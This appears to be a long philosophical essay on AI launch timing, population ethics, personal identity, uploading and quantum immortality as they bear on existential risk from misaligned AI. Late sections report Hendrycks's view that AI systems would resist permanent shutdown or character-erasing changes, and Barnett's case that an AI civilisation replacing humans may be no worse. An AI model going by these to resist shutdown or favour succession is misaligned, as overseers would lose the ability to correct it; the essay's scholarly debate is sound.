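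The same problem arises for whole societies. A cheap energy policy might cause floods and droughts that kill people centuries later. It would also change when people have children, and therefore which children they have, so its victims would never have existed under a cleaner policy. If an outcome is worse only when it is worse for someone, choosing the cheap policy does not make the outcome worse. The date of a superintelligence launch would also affect who is born. A strict person-affecting view therefore gives almost no weight to the welfare of later generations, even when humanity survives.

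Parfit argues that existence can benefit a person. His opponents reply that a benefit must leave someone better off than they would otherwise have been, and a person who never exists has no level of welfare to compare. Parfit answers that a good life can be good in itself for the person who lives it. He points out that many of his opponents accept a similar claim about harm, that it is bad for someone to be brought into existence for fifty years of suffering, although never existing would not have been better for that person.

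He therefore proposes the Wide Principle, under which an outcome is in one way worse if it benefits people less than another outcome would have, even if the two outcomes involve different people. On this principle, it would probably be very much worse if everyone chose a thousand years of life without children. He adds that it would be similarly wrong to increase or ignore existential risks.

Another argument against counting possible people is that an act can be wrong only if it wrongs someone, and nobody can complain of never having been born. Parfit agrees that this has some moral force. But people who do come to exist can be grateful for their lives, and he thinks morality includes giving people reasons for gratitude as well as avoiding complaints, though he allows that avoiding complaints may matter more.

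A person could give future people some weight, but less than people alive today. Under Bostrom's lower estimate, the future population would be more than ten trillion times the present one, so even a very small weight might be enough for future people's interests to outweigh those of the present population. But accepting that future people count doesn't commit anyone to adding up their welfare as Bostrom does. Parfit wanted to avoid what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better than a smaller one with excellent lives.

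### Two exchange rates

The figures in this example are not Bostrom's. Suppose that launching AI today carries a 20% risk of killing everyone, and that each year of waiting forfeits a fraction h of the benefits of success. A one-year delay is then worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than about (1 − 0.2) × h. The value of h is roughly the annual risk of death for a self-interested person who could live very long after a successful launch, and one billionth for an impartial planner with a billion-year future at stake.

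| Who decides | Yearly cost of waiting (h) | Smallest worthwhile cut from a one-year delay | Longest delay worth a one-point cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man of eighty | 5% | 4 points | 3 months |
| Average person in Bostrom's models | 2.5% | 2 points | 6 months |
| Healthy young adult | 0.1% | 0.08 points | 12 years |
| Impartial planner | one billionth | 0.00000008 points | 12 million years |

To justify waiting, the average person needs a reduction in risk 25 million times as large as the planner does. If a year of safety research lowered the risk from 20% to 19%, only the planner would choose to wait.

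But the planner's figure leaves out other dangers that could destroy humanity in the meantime. Damon Binder's *a simple model of agi deployment risk* includes a background risk of extinction from dangers such as nuclear war and engineered pandemics, which superintelligence might prevent. The planner then faces the same trade-off as the young adult. With the background risk of 0.1% a year in Binder's example, a one-percentage-point cut in AI risk is worth about 12 years of delay instead of 12 million.

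The best launch dates differ much less than the exchange rates. If research reduces the 20% risk at a rate of 10% a year, the average person should want to launch at once. The planner in Binder's example should wait about 30 years, until the risk is 1%. Without any background risk, the planner should wait about 170 years, until the risk is one in 100 million and another year of research would barely reduce it. At the current death rate, nearly two billion people would die during even the 30-year wait. An impartial planner accepts those deaths for the sake of a much larger number of future people.

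Binder concludes from the gap between selfish and impartial actors that publishing a new safety technique could increase existential risk. The technique might make a launch safe enough to tempt a selfish actor but still too dangerous for humanity as a whole.

### When the two standards agree

Everyone favors a pause if it makes a launch safer quickly enough. Bostrom assumes that safety research moves rapidly just after the system is ready, and at that pace even the 80-year-old man agrees with the impartial planner that a short pause is worthwhile.

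The best launch date for young people is also closer to the planner's than the best date for old people is. If the young adult's hazard again doubles every eight years and the starting risk is 20%, her best launch date is about 16 years away, compared with 30 years for the planner in Binder's example.

Very long lives also bring the self-interested and impartial standards closer together. If survivors of a successful launch could live for a billion years, a catastrophe would deprive a young woman alive today of a future as long as the one humanity would lose. She would still be less willing than the impartial planner to wait for the launch, because she might die before it, and the planner doesn't mind if other people enjoy the future instead.

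Progress against ageing could remove much of this remaining conflict. Bostrom imagines people becoming confident that age-related decline will slow by 90% within five years, without superintelligence. He says it might then make sense to wait 50 years before launching it, because people would be less likely to die during that wait than during a ten-year wait today.

### Is extinction the main thing to prevent?

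Even if the distant future matters enormously, that may not mean people should concentrate on existential risk. Bostrom called reducing this risk "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians. He also proposed Maxipok, a rule of thumb that people acting for the impartial good should maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), a paper from the research organisation Forethought, argues that following this rule can lead to bad decisions.

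The paper divides the effect of an action into two parts:

(Px − Pb) × Kb + Px × (Kx − Kb).

P is the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids it. x stands for taking the action, and b for wasting the time or money instead. The first part, which is the only one Maxipok considers, is the value of making a good future more likely. The second is the value of making that future better.

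Suppose terrorists with biological weapons have a 1% chance of killing everyone this century. A strong world government would remove this danger, but it would be authoritarian and make civilisation 5% less valuable forever. If a future with neither extinction nor this government is worth 100, the expected value is 99 without the government and 95 with it, yet following Maxipok would mean choosing the government.

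Such choices might arise soon, because advanced AI could make political arrangements permanent. A government could have AI systems enforce a constitution, and the systems could copy themselves exactly, store backups and check that their goals had not changed. The paper calls such a nearly irreversible state "lock-in" and judges it at least as likely this century as extinction. It recommends distributing power over AI widely, encouraging moral debate before anything becomes permanent, and possibly delaying advanced AI to allow more time for deliberation.

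Maxipok would be safe to follow if nearly all possible futures were either almost worthless or almost ideal. Bostrom has suggested this may be roughly true, since extinction either happens or does not, and sufficiently good civilisations might gradually approach the best path. But the paper argues that an immortal dictator might never discover what is good, or might not care about it.

Value might also have an upper limit that most decent futures would come close to. A world of a hundred billion happy, free people seems nearly as good as a world could be. But there seems to be no limit to how bad a future can be, since ten times as many people in agony is plausibly ten times as bad. Reducing the suffering in bad futures could then be extremely valuable. Even a tiny chance of the worst futures could make human survival bad in expectation, so this view gives little support to Maxipok.

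A third possibility is that the best use of resources is thousands of times better than any ordinary use, so only near-perfect futures have much value. The paper leaves this open and notes that different groups might divide space between them, with anywhere from none to all of it going to the best uses.

Supporters of Maxipok could also argue that the effects of every change except extinction eventually fade. But if only the end of civilisation has permanent effects, misaligned AI may no longer be a priority, because AI systems that killed everyone could continue the civilisation humans began.

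The size of the risk determines how much the paper's argument lowers the priority of misaligned AI. If the risk from AI is 20% and a surviving civilisation would be worth 100, removing the risk raises the expected value of the future from 80 to 100. Making the surviving civilisation 5% better raises it only to 84. An improvement of 25% would be needed to equal removing the risk, and nobody knows whether gains of that size are possible or how hard either task would be. The argument gives an impartial person other things to work on, but it doesn't favour an earlier launch. A self-interested person has reason to care about permanent institutions mainly for the years they expect to live under them, so these institutions matter more to someone who hopes to live 1,400 years than to someone with 40 years left.

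### AI successors

Misaligned AI might build a civilisation of its own, whereas an asteroid that killed everyone might leave none. In his 2024 essay *Analyzing the moral value of unaligned AIs*, Matthew Barnett argues that total utilitarians, who value happiness or satisfied preferences regardless of who has them, have no clear reason to regard an AI civilisation as worse than a future directed by humans. He concludes that, for utilitarians, the value of aligning AI with human preferences is very uncertain and plausibly close to neutral. He does not doubt that alignment is valuable for people alive today, though he thinks long delays would deprive them of large benefits.

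One reply is that misaligned AI might not be conscious. Barnett answers that consciousness seems to have evolved separately in octopuses and humans, and that many leading theories explain it by kinds of information processing that advanced AI would probably share. He also sees little reason to expect only aligned systems to be conscious, since misaligned ones would have similar training. An AI with an arbitrary goal, such as making paperclips, might still take satisfaction in achieving it.

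Barnett also considers whether aligned AI would be more likely to fill the universe with happy beings, since some humans want this. He thinks the argument is weak because few people are total utilitarians, and most would probably use their new wealth for themselves and their families. He expects conscious AI systems to arise mainly as a by-product of economic activity, whether or not AI is aligned.

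A reply to Barnett's essay disputes this last point. It predicts that the vast majority of value will come from people or AI systems that deliberately try to create it, not as a side effect of economic production. Even a small group of humans with this aim could then make a human-directed future far better. Barnett himself quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano's warning that comparing AI to corporations is as realistic as comparing it to children, and that an automated PepsiCo might spread through the universe in pursuit of something like profit.

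If humans remained in control, they could choose to create happy digital minds, so an impartial person should compare misaligned AI with a future that might contain many such minds as well as people. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) describes how digital minds might gain much more well-being than humans from the same resources. They could think thousands of times faster, need less to live on, and feel pleasures as intense as the worst pains. If the energy that keeps one human alive for a month could sustain ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. Shulman and Bostrom warn that ignoring the interests of such minds could be a moral catastrophe, but that a naive attempt to respect them could be disastrous for humanity.

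The impartial answer would change little if an AI civilisation had some value. If a future under misaligned AI were worth 90% as much as one directed by humans, avoiding it would save only a tenth of the value of the future. In the earlier example without background risk, a one-year delay would then have to lower the risk by about one part in 100 million to be worthwhile, instead of one in a billion. The planner would still be far more patient than any living person, and would become as impatient as the average person only if the two futures differed in value by about one part in 20 million.

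Barnett's argument is therefore much stronger if it shows that nobody can tell which future would be better, because an impartial person would then have no clear long-term reason to prefer human survival. If the AI civilisation seemed likely to be even slightly better, then letting it replace humans would be the right choice under the same calculation that makes future people outweigh the eight billion alive today. One reader of *There are two moral worldviews*, an online post that rejects AI succession, finds this less alarming if alignment succeeds, because an aligned AI would replace humans only if that were the right thing to do. A misaligned AI might replace them even if it were wrong. A self-interested person would take no consolation in the happiness of the AI systems that killed her, unless one of them could somehow be a continuation of herself.

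## Thought experiments about identity: whose survival is at stake

Whether an AI system could continue the life of a woman it had killed depends on what makes someone the same person over time, a question philosophers call the problem of personal identity. The life-expectancy models assume an answer. They count every year after a successful launch as a year for the person who hoped for it, even if she spends most of those years in a new body or inside a computer.

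### Three accounts of survival

On biological accounts, a person survives as long as a particular human organism, or at least its brain, stays alive. The best-known version is animalism, which Sauchelli describes in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks* as the view that each of us is an organism of the species Homo sapiens. If machines kept a man's body alive after he had permanently lost all memory and consciousness, an animalist would say that he had survived.

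Psychological accounts require psychological continuity: overlapping chains of memory, intention and character. Their supporters disagree about which mental states matter, how many must carry over from one day to the next, and whether the same brain has to produce them. Much of the support comes from intuitions about brain transplants. If surgeons moved a woman's brain into another body, and the person who woke up had her memories, many people would say she had changed bodies.

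Biological and psychological accounts are usually forms of reductionism, the view that being the same person consists in physical or psychological relations and involves no further fact. The third account is non-reductionist: someone could know everything about two people's cells, memories and experiences and still not know whether they were the same person. The missing fact might be about a soul, but one can believe in further facts without believing in souls.

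The accounts usually give these verdicts on two test cases:

| Account | What must continue | A machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy | The body lives on without memory or consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | The organism or its brain | Death | Survival |
| Psychological | Memory, intention and character | Survival | Death |
| Further fact | The same subject | Unknown | Unknown |

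Philosophers disagree about what it takes for a person to survive. *Mind Uploading* (Chalmers, 2014) reports a 2009 survey of 931 philosophers in which 34% leaned towards a psychological account of personal identity, 17% towards a biological account and 12% towards a further-fact view. Asked about a machine that destroys a traveller and builds a copy from new matter, 38% leaned towards calling it survival and 31% towards calling it death. Of those who supported psychological accounts, 67% chose survival, while 70% of those who supported biological accounts chose death.

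### Parfit's argument that identity is not what matters

Parfit made that machine famous in his book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A scanner on Earth records the state of every cell in his body, then destroys the body. Another machine on Mars builds a replica, which remembers stepping into the scanner and carries on with his plans. In a second version, the Branch Line case, the scanner leaves his body intact but damages his heart, so that he will die within days. He can talk to his replica on Mars, so they are clearly two people. Parfit argues that dying in this way is about as good as ordinary survival, because the replica will have the life he would have had.

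In the fission case, Parfit's body is dying, and surgeons transplant each half of his brain into the body of one of his two identical brothers. Each half can support his memories and character, and both patients wake up believing they are Parfit. If only one operation had succeeded, he would have survived as that patient. He can't be both of them, because they are two people, and nothing makes one a better candidate than the other. It seems to follow that he is neither. But a double success can hardly be as bad as death when either success alone would have been survival. Parfit concludes that a person can have everything worth wanting in survival even if nobody in the future is that person. (On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, something like fission may happen to everyone all the time.)

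The Combined Spectrum is a range of operations in which surgeons replace more and more of Parfit's cells with copies of the film star Greta Garbo's. He survives if they replace 1%, but replacing them all destroys him and makes a copy of Garbo. If every case in between had a definite answer, one additional cell would somewhere make the difference between life and death, which is hard to believe. Parfit thinks that the question "Is this person me?" is empty in the middle cases, because someone who knew which cells and memories remained would have nothing left to discover.

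On Parfit's view, what matters is psychological continuity together with connectedness, which consists of direct links such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention. He calls the combination Relation R. Moore and Gottlieb explain in *Never forget where you came from* that identity either holds or doesn't, while Relation R comes in degrees.

### Lewis's reply

The philosopher David Lewis agreed with Parfit that Relation R matters, but thought this was compatible with the ordinary belief that identity matters. He regarded a person as made up of a series of short-lived stages. Two people can share their stages before a fission, just as two roads can share a stretch before they separate. On this view, nobody divides, because two people were present all along.

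Parfit objected that one of the two people in a fission case might die early. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, calls them C1 and C2. They share a wish to survive before the fission, but C1 dies almost immediately afterward, while C2 lives for many years. If C1's wish comes true only because C2 lives on, the wrong person seems to have survived.

Lewis replies that C1 could not have wished for his own survival in particular. A shared stage does the thinking for both men, so it cannot want different things for C1 and C2. They can only have a plural wish, either the weak one that at least one of them survives or the strong one that both do. Lewis thinks the wish is mainly the weak one. If C1 had the strong wish, then C2 had it too and would also have failed to get it, although he clearly has what matters in survival. Two men who don't know a fission is coming would each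 think "let me survive". Lewis says this wish rests on the false belief that only one person is there. He infers that they must also have the weak wish, and that everyone else must too.

He tests the idea with a kind of insurance from a novel by Justin Leiber. A company records your mind from time to time, and after a fatal accident it plays the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. Someone who would be satisfied with this policy mainly has the weak wish.

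The reply is less convincing once the two men have separated, because C1 then has thoughts of his own and can want C1 to live. If he has a fatal accident an hour after making a recording, the policy fulfils the wish he had before the recording but not the one he has as he dies. A person who stored a backup before the launch of superintelligence would be in the same position. The backup might one day wake up, if anyone remained to restore it, but the person who made it would still face death.

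### In defence of bodies and further facts

Animalists use an ordinary case to argue that a person is a human animal. When a person sits thinking, a human animal with a working brain sits in the same place and seems to think the same thoughts. It is simpler to suppose that the person is the animal than that there are two thinkers. An animalist can then reject the first step of the fission argument, that a person survives if only one half of their brain is successfully transplanted. Half a brain is an organ, not an organism, so the animal stays on the operating table and dies.

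Animalism doesn't settle what a person should care about. An animalist could believe he would die during the operation and still think the two patients would give him nearly everything he wanted from survival.

Moore and Gottlieb consider a defence of the biological self against Parfit. Living things have kept themselves distinct from the rest of the world for billions of years, and bodily identity gives clear answers in nearly every situation people actually face. A theory of rational concern might need nothing more, especially if the machines in the thought experiments are impossible. Moore and Gottlieb cite Peter Godfrey-Smith, who argues that minds depend on a particular kind of biological basis and are less portable than people often suppose. Parfit had replied to part of this defence by arguing that evolution would have made animals care about their own futures whether or not that concern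 was justified, so the fact that everyone has it is no evidence that it is justified.

The biological defence is good enough for judging how much to fear heart disease, or a misaligned AI that kills everyone, but it is less useful to someone deciding whether moving into a computer would save them, because ordinary life never raises that question.

Supporters of the further fact can appeal to a different case, in which Chalmers imagines an identical twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same kinds of conscious states. If someone killed Chalmers and spared the twin, Chalmers would be dead, so having the same organisation is not enough for being the same person. A reductionist can explain this by noting that the twin's memories do not come from Chalmers's life. That explanation is harder to give in the fission case, where both patients inherit the same past. Before the operation,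 the man might know exactly what will happen to each half of his brain and still wonder which bed he will wake up in.

In *The Singularity*, a 2012 reply to his critics, Chalmers calls this deep kind of survival "Edenic" because our intuitions suggest we have it. He doubts that it exists. If it did, nobody could check for it, and a person could fall asleep and be replaced by a different subject with the same memories without anyone noticing.

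### Does reductionism weaken self-interest?

If Parfit is right, only Relation R could justify a person's special concern for their own future. But this relation weakens over the years, and something similar connects different people who share memories and feelings. Moore and Gottlieb conclude that we should distinguish less sharply between our own future and other people's, and care more about others than we normally do. Parfit also found death less frightening on this view. His death would break the direct links between his present and future experiences, but other people would still remember him and be influenced by his ideas.

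This reading changes the results of the life-expectancy models, because most of the benefit of a successful launch comes centuries later. Suppose that a person's concern for her future self halves every 50 years (an invented rate), as memories fade and her character changes. The 1,400 years after a launch are then worth about 69 years to her now, and the usual 40 years are worth about 26. If the choice is between launching now and never launching, the highest risk of catastrophe she should accept falls from 97% to about 62%. If the risk starts at 20% and research reduces it by 10% a year, the best delay grows from eight months to about 20 months. But a one-percentage-point cut in the risk is also worth less to her, about eight months of life instead of 14 years.

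Someone who accepts reductionism can also refuse to discount the future at all. Connectedness fades over time, but a woman could still be continuous with herself 1,000 years later through an unbroken chain of memories and intentions. If this continuity is what matters, reading Parfit has taught her what her reasons for self-concern consist in without weakening them.

Someone who becomes less attached to her own future would not automatically become more impartial. She might care less about the future altogether. To be impartial, she must also believe that suffering and happiness give her reasons to act no matter who experiences them. Parfit believed this, but it doesn't follow from reductionism.

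He distinguished two ways of accepting reductionism. On the Moderate View, Relation R justifies special concern for one's own future, and on the Extreme View nothing does. Chalmers leans towards the Extreme View if there is no deep further fact. He thinks people cared about memory and continuity only because they took them as signs of deep survival, so without it these relations give little reason for concern. He adds that he finds this concern "impossible to abandon" whether or not it is rational. The psychologist Susan Blackmore, in *She won't be me*, tries to live with a similar view. Each time she seems to be conscious, she believes, a new and short-lived self has appeared, and she tries to be constantly willing to let it go. (Psychologists have tested whether beliefs of this kind reduce the fear of death.)

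An AI catastrophe would also remove most of the comfort Parfit found. After an ordinary death, friends remember the dead person and children carry on some of their projects. If everyone dies, no one is left to do either. A reductionist might therefore fear death from cancer less than most people do, yet consider death in a global catastrophe much worse than death from cancer.

### Uncertainty about whose experiences are one's own

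The 2026 essay *An analysis of decision-making under uncertainty about personal identity* tries to derive concern for everyone from self-interest and uncertainty alone. It contrasts closed individualism, the view that each person is a separate subject, with open individualism, the view that there is in some sense a single subject who lives every life. Nobody can tell from experience which is true, because each life would feel the same from the inside. Nobody can experience their own permanent absence either. A rational egoist should therefore give open individualism some probability and treat the pain of others as possibly her own. The essay calls this "eternalized expected utility".

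Its author describes the work as speculative. The online forum LessWrong automatically rejected it under a rule against texts that rely heavily on language models, though the author reports using one only for some editing and rewriting. The argument is still worth answering, because uncertainty about identity is real and expected-value reasoning usually takes uncertainty into account.

One can resist this argument at several points. A patient awaiting a general anaesthetic can be nearly certain that she will feel nothing during surgery, although she will never experience feeling nothing. Likewise, nobody could experience permanent oblivion after death, but that doesn't make it improbable or support the idea that the patient will wake up as somebody else.

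The essay also starts from reductionism, which fits badly with the uncertainty its argument needs about who will have an experience. If identity consists in physical and psychological relations, a woman who knows she has no such relation to a stranger knows that the stranger's pain won't be hers. To wonder whether it might be, she has to suspect there is a further fact about who has an experience. She could also accept that a single subject lives every life but care only about the parts of that subject's experience that share her memories and plans.

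Small probabilities cause another difficulty. Suppose an egoist gives open individualism a one-in-a-million chance of being true. If its truth would make everyone's welfare count as hers, the eight billion other people together have the expected weight of 8,000 lives like her own, so she should give up almost everything for them. The essay denies that its reasoning leads to total altruism, but it gives no rule for comparing the two possibilities that avoids this result.

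Even if the argument worked, it would not give an egoist a clear reason to prevent human extinction. If she might be every conscious being, she might also be any conscious AI systems that replace humanity. She would then have to decide, as an impartial person would, whether the AI systems' lives would be as good as the human lives they displaced.

### Concern in degrees

Instead of asking whether a future being is or is not oneself, one could care about each being in proportion to how much of oneself it carries. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, proposes this mainly as a theory of what AI agents should care about, since they can split into copies and merge again, but he applies it to humans as well. An agent adds up the wellbeing of all beings, each multiplied by its connectedness to the agent:

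S = Σ c(i) × w(i).

Here w(i) is the wellbeing of being i, and c(i) is its connectedness, from 0 to 1. An egoist gives herself a connectedness of 1 and everyone else 0. A utilitarian gives everyone the same connectedness.

Hendrycks measures connectedness by shared information, with less credit for information that many beings carry. If the pieces of information that make up a person are independent of one another, the formula is

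c(i) = (1/H) × Σ H(X)/n(X).

The sum covers each piece of information X that being i shares with the person. H(X) is the amount of information in that piece, n(X) is the number of existing beings that carry it, and H is the person's total. A private memory that only a wife and husband share adds a lot to the sum, while the ability to speak English adds almost nothing.

Hendrycks estimates the connectedness of a typical person to herself at 0.577, to an only child at 0.085, and to a stranger from the same culture at 7.5 × 10^-12. Suppose that Anna has died after a machine copied her brain into a computer. Hendrycks gives no figure for an upload, so I assume that Anna's is conscious and inherits her full connectedness of 0.577. I also assume that everyone in the example has a wellbeing of 100.

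| Being | Connectedness to Anna | Wellbeing | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna's upload | 0.577 (assumed) | 100 | 57.7 |
| Her only child | 0.085 | 100 | 8.5 |
| A stranger | 7.5 × 10^-12 | 100 | 7.5 × 10^-10 |

The upload's welfare counts nearly seven times as much as the child's. If Anna were still alive with ten good years left, then under the formula she should give them up for her child only if the child gained at least 68 equally good years. Many parents would do it for far less. All the strangers in the world have a combined connectedness of about 0.007, so their deaths together would matter to Anna only a twelfth as much as her child's death.

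Hendrycks calls his estimates illustrative and says they rest partly on informed guesses. He thinks strangers still count enough to justify collective aid and a prohibition on cruelty, and that people have further reasons to maintain a society in which nobody preys on others. But on these figures, eigenism is much closer to self-interest than to impartial concern. Human extinction would be roughly 1.6 times as bad for Anna as her death alone, which only slightly raises the priority of AI risk over private dangers such as cancer. People in the distant future would add very little to the loss, because connectedness fades as information passes between generations.

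Dividing credit among copies also has odd results. If Anna and her upload were both alive, each would have about half the weight that Anna had before, so an hour of agony for Anna would count half as much, even though a duplicate in another room doesn't make her pain any less bad. Similarly, if a million unhappy people who share only general human traits with Anna were to die, happier people would receive their share of the credit for those traits, and the total would go up. Hendrycks relies on the same arithmetic when he argues that adding a vast population of barely happy people would make a flourishing community worse off.

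Hendrycks considers the division of credit an advantage for an AI agent. An AI might run 1,000 identical copies of itself for a large task and shut down 999 afterwards. Since the last copy preserves everything, the AI loses almost nothing and has little reason to resist. Hendrycks also hopes that AI systems with long private histories with particular people would come to regard those people's welfare as part of their own.

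He expects such systems to resist the permanent shutdown of every connected model and any changes that would erase their characters. But people might need to shut down or change a misaligned AI in these ways. An AI devoted to one user might also care very little about strangers, as Anna does on Hendrycks's figures. He answers that many AI systems would have different human companions and would act together against any threat to humanity.

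### Uploading as survival

Anna's upload can continue her life only if it is conscious. Chalmers argues that it could be, using a thought experiment in which surgeons gradually replace a brain with silicon parts that behave exactly like the neurons they replace. The patient would still act normally and insist that nothing had changed. It seems very unlikely that her consciousness would vanish when one tiny part was replaced. If it faded slowly, she would be badly wrong about her own experience while her mind functioned as well as ever. Chalmers finds it most plausible that she would stay fully conscious. Philosophers who think consciousness is essentially biological disagree.

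He then considers whether the upload would be the same person. If a machine scans a man called Dave without harming him, the biological Dave still has Dave's job, friends and possessions, and the digital one seems to be a copy. Destroying the original doesn't seem to make the copy any more Dave. But suppose surgeons replace 1% of his brain each month for 100 months. It is hard to believe that any single operation would kill him. If he survives them all, he has moved into a computer, and he would presumably also survive if the surgeons worked over a few hours or minutes. It is then hard to explain why replacing everything at once would kill him.

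Both arguments have possible answers. Someone who believes that Dave survives could treat the harmless scan as a case of fission, in which both later Daves have what matters. On closest-continuer theories, a person survives as whichever later being continues them best, so the digital Dave would be Dave only if the original was gone. A sceptic could say that survival depends on the intermediate stages, when the brain is partly replaced, and that an instant upload lacks these stages. Chalmers is unsure whether a person would survive instant uploading and would hesitate before trying it, but he is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading.

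Some of Chalmers's critics reject both. Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider object that an upload could jump from one country to another without passing through the places between, which objects cannot do. Chalmers answers that universities and databases can move this way. He adds that nothing jumps in gradual uploading, because the new parts work together with the old ones throughout. Goldwater, in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, like a novel that exists in many printed copies, whereas the leading theories of identity treat a mind as a particular thing. Walker (2011), by contrast, sees the problems of identity in *Personal Identity and Uploading* as no harder than those of moving a mind into another body.

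Uploading also may not give a person what she wanted. *the personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that living on matters only if identity is a further fact, but that the usual reasons for thinking people could survive as uploads assume that it isn't. The dilemma is much weaker if the Moderate View is right, since psychological continuity would then justify wanting to wake up as an upload.

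Jesse Prinz argues in *Singularity and Inevitable Doom* that Chalmers's reasons for expecting rapidly improving machines would also imply that superintelligent machines already exist, in which case people are doomed. Chalmers reads Prinz as also sympathetic to the Extreme View, that nobody has any special reason to care about their own future. On that view, no one needs to know whether an upload would be them. But Chalmers points out that people who cared about their future uploads as they now care about their future bodies would be no worse off with uploading than with ordinary survival.

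Someone who dies before a successful launch might also return later through what Chalmers describes as reconstructive uploading, in which a superintelligence rebuilds a mind from brain scans, genes, recordings, writings and the memories of friends. Whether this counts as survival depends on the same disputes, and on how much the records preserve. Chalmers also wonders whether anyone in the future would bother to rebuild billions of dead people.

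Like cryonics, the possibility of being reconstructed after death slightly favours a later launch. Suppose a woman with the average mortality rate Bostrom uses thinks there is a 25% chance that a friendly superintelligence would reconstruct her, and research cuts the AI risk at a rate of 10% a year. If she is certain that the result would be her, the risk at which she should stop waiting falls from 20% to about 16%. If she gives that only a 40% chance, it falls to about 18%. Reconstruction offers little protection, though, against a misaligned AI that would not bring anyone back.

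### Could some AI systems be "us"?

Definitions of existential risk refer to "humanity", and Sauchelli asks who belongs to it. If future environmental damage turned our descendants into a new species that still spoke our languages and enjoyed our music, few people would say that we had gone extinct. Bostrom and other philosophers who write about existential risk seem to accept that humanity could outlast Homo sapiens. But if they define "humanity" broadly enough, it may also include some of the AI systems they fear.

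Animalism holds that we are organisms, so a computer could never be one of us, and an AI takeover that killed all humans would be our extinction. Sauchelli points out that animalists would, awkwardly, also have to count it as extinction if people survived an environmental disaster by replacing nearly all of their bodies with machinery while keeping their brains and memories. Many people who worry about existential risk would say that humanity had narrowly survived.

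On a psychological account, whether an AI could be one of us depends on what minds require. Ordinary AI systems are excluded if consciousness needs living tissue, but if the right kind of information processing is enough, an AI with consciousness and suitably connected memories and intentions might be one of us. If a pandemic killed every human being despite such systems' efforts to stop it, Sauchelli thinks that people who hold this view would have reason to prefer a future in which the systems survived to one in which nobody remained. They might also have to count an event that erased everyone's memories as an existential risk, since it could end our existence while leaving our bodies alive.

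He doubts that today's AI systems could be some of us, because he isn't convinced that digital systems can have the kind of consciousness that matters to our identity. Elizabeth Finneron-Burns would exclude them because she defines humanity partly in terms of human bodies. Her reason is that it may matter to people that beings with such bodies survive and achieve things. Sauchelli finds this unpersuasive unless she can explain why sharing a human body should matter enough to guide important choices.

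Being the same kind of thing as a person is different from being that person. A newborn baby in another country is one of us by any definition, but her birth doesn't save anyone who dies that day. Similarly, an AI could have a mind just like a human one but share no memories with anyone who had ever lived. If it killed everyone, its victims would be just as dead as if an unconscious machine had killed them. How we define "us" therefore doesn't change the reason that a self-interested person, or someone who cares only about people now alive, has to prevent the catastrophe.

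An impartial person doesn't need to settle the definition either, since calling AI systems human doesn't make their lives any better. Sauchelli's question matters more in practice to people who value humanity's survival for its own sake. They might accept conscious AI systems as humanity's heirs if those systems remembered human lives and continued human projects. Misaligned AI would be a poor candidate, since it would have little reason to continue those projects.

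## Arguments from quantum branching: whether one would survive anyway

If the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is true, someone would probably survive any disaster in at least one branch of reality. Some people infer that they will always find themselves alive, so misaligned AI could never end their lives from their own point of view. *Falsifiable Tests for Theories that Govern How an Individual's Conscious Experience Traverses* (2023) notes that most modern discussions reject this inference, even those that accept many worlds. On the usual view, a danger that kills a person in 99% of branches is as bad as an ordinary 99% risk of death.

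### Many worlds and branch weight

An atom can be in a combination of two states, such as spinning "up" and spinning "down", but a physicist who measures it sees only one result. On the traditional account, the measurement makes the combination collapse at random into a single state. In 1957 the American physicist Hugh Everett proposed that it never collapses. Tegmark (1997), in *The Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics*, explains that Everett needed only one assumption, that every isolated system, including the whole universe, always obeys the Schrödinger equation. The measurement then makes the physicist part of the combination:

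a × (up) + b × (down) → a × (up, and she sees "up") + b × (down, and she sees "down").

Each part on the right is a branch. Both versions of the physicist remember the same past, and each sees one definite result. Contact with air, light and other surroundings quickly stops the branches from affecting each other in any noticeable way.

The numbers a and b are amplitudes, and squaring each one gives the weight of its branch. If a is 0.6 and b is 0.8, the weights are 0.36 and 0.64. In repeated experiments, physicists see "up" about 36% of the time and "down" about 64%, a regularity known as the Born rule. On the many-worlds interpretation both results occur every time, so philosophers disagree about why a branch's weight should guide expectations the way a probability does.

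Tegmark describes one way real uncertainty can arise. While a physicist sleeps, assistants measure an atom and put her bed in one of two identical rooms depending on the result. When she wakes up, she doesn't know which room she is in, even if she knows everything about the experiment. This is self-locating uncertainty, and she can use the branch weights as her odds.

The arguments that follow depend on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, which may be false. The leading interpretations predict the same results in ordinary experiments, so the choice between them remains open. In an informal poll at a 1997 workshop, many worlds received 8 of 48 votes, the traditional Copenhagen interpretation received 13, and 18 went to none of the options or to "undecided".

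### The claim of quantum immortality

Tegmark's paper popularized a thought experiment in which a quantum event with two equally weighted outcomes, repeated ten times, either kills an experimenter instantly or leaves her unharmed each time. If the wavefunction collapses, she has one chance in 1,024 of surviving. On the many-worlds interpretation, a branch with a weight of 1/1,024 is certain to contain a living experimenter who remembers all ten rounds. Tegmark argued that she should expect to experience survival, because there is nothing to experience in the other branches. The survivor could rule out collapse with 99.9% confidence, but she could never convince anyone else, because her colleagues would have seen her die in almost all of the final branches.

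More rounds make no difference to the argument. *Quantum Immortality and Non-Classical Logic* (2020) sets it out for many trials in succession, after which one version of the observer is still guaranteed to be alive in some branch. Quantum immortality extends the claim to every cause of death, because there is nearly always a tiny chance that a failing heart recovers or a car just misses. Everett's biographer wrote that he firmly believed his theory guaranteed him immortality. *Forever and Again*, an article by Alexey Turchin, gives two conditions for such immortality: a huge universe and a "copy-friendly" theory of personal identity. (Distant duplicates in an infinite universe might serve as well as quantum branches.)

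Tegmark himself doubts the extension. *Many-Worlds Interpretations Can Not Imply 'Quantum Immortality'* (Mallah, 2009) quotes a note in which he says that if the argument were flawless, he should expect to be the oldest person on the planet. He answers that ordinary dying is gradual, with awareness fading as brain cells fail until too little is left for the end to matter.

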